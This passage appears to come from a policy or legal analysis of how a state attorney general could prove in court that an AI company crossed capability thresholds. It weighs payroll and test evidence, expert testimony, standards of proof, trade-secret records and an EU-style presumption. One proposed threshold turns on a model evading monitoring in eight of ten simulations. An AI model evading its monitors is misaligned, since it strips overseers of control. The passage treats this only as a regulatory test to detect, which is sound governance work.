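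If the threshold is full replacement of the research staff at up to five times the cost, the attorney general can use payroll records, computing bills and a test of the models on past projects as evidence. Suppose the payroll is $100 million and AI would cost $300 million, which is well under the $500 million limit. In the test, the models do 138 of 150 projects as well as the staff did. The other 12 all required someone to notice that an approach was failing and abandon it. The company will argue that research can't continue without that skill. It will probably win, because the attorney general has to prove that the models can replace the whole staff, and one important exception is enough to defeat that claim.

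If a law's threshold were "human-level general intelligence," one side would call a professor to testify that the models reason, and the other would call one to testify that they imitate reasoning. Both could cite the same test results. The judge would have no good way to choose between them, so the attorney general would probably lose for lack of proof. A thin version would work better, such as a threshold met when a model evades monitoring in eight of ten new simulations. The court could examine the logs, and the company's best argument would be that the simulations were unrealistic.

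The standard of proof can matter as much as the threshold itself. In a dispute over whether progress had reached double its old pace, both sides would hire statisticians. If their best estimate were 1.9, as METR's was for Anthropic, with the same wide margin of error, the attorney general would probably fall just short of proving a doubling. The same estimate would easily meet a standard like Google's "cannot rule out".

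The result might change if an expected doubling also counted, as it does in Anthropic's policy. The attorney general could then use the company's internal forecasts and anything it had told investors as powerful evidence. But a company that expected its forecasts to be used in court might stop writing them down, and everyone would lose the earliest warning available.

| Threshold | Attorney general's best evidence | Company's best reply |
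|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | Chip logs | The chips ran more slowly than claimed |
| Replacing the whole staff | Payroll, computing bills, a trial on past projects | One essential kind of work that the models can't do |
| Human-level general intelligence | Expert opinion | Opposing expert opinion |
| Evading monitors in eight of ten simulations | Test logs | The simulations were unrealistic |
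| Doubling the pace of progress | Capability scores over time | The estimate is uncertain, or new chips explain the gain |
| Expecting to double it | Internal forecasts, statements to investors | The forecasts were speculative |

The attorney general needs the company's records in all of these cases except perhaps the dispute between the professors, and much of their content may be as secret as the evidence METR saw at Anthropic. California lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish under the law, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. A court could therefore order a company to hand it over and could then examine it in private.

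Legislators could make the replacement case fairer by borrowing the EU's presumption. The law could presume that a company had crossed its replacement threshold once its models did 90% of a random sample of past projects as well as the staff had. In the example, the models did 92%, so the company would have to prove that the 12 failures mattered. It could show how often its researchers abandon a failing approach and what happens to a project when nobody abandons it. The company has those records, whereas the attorney general would have to guess which ones to ask for.
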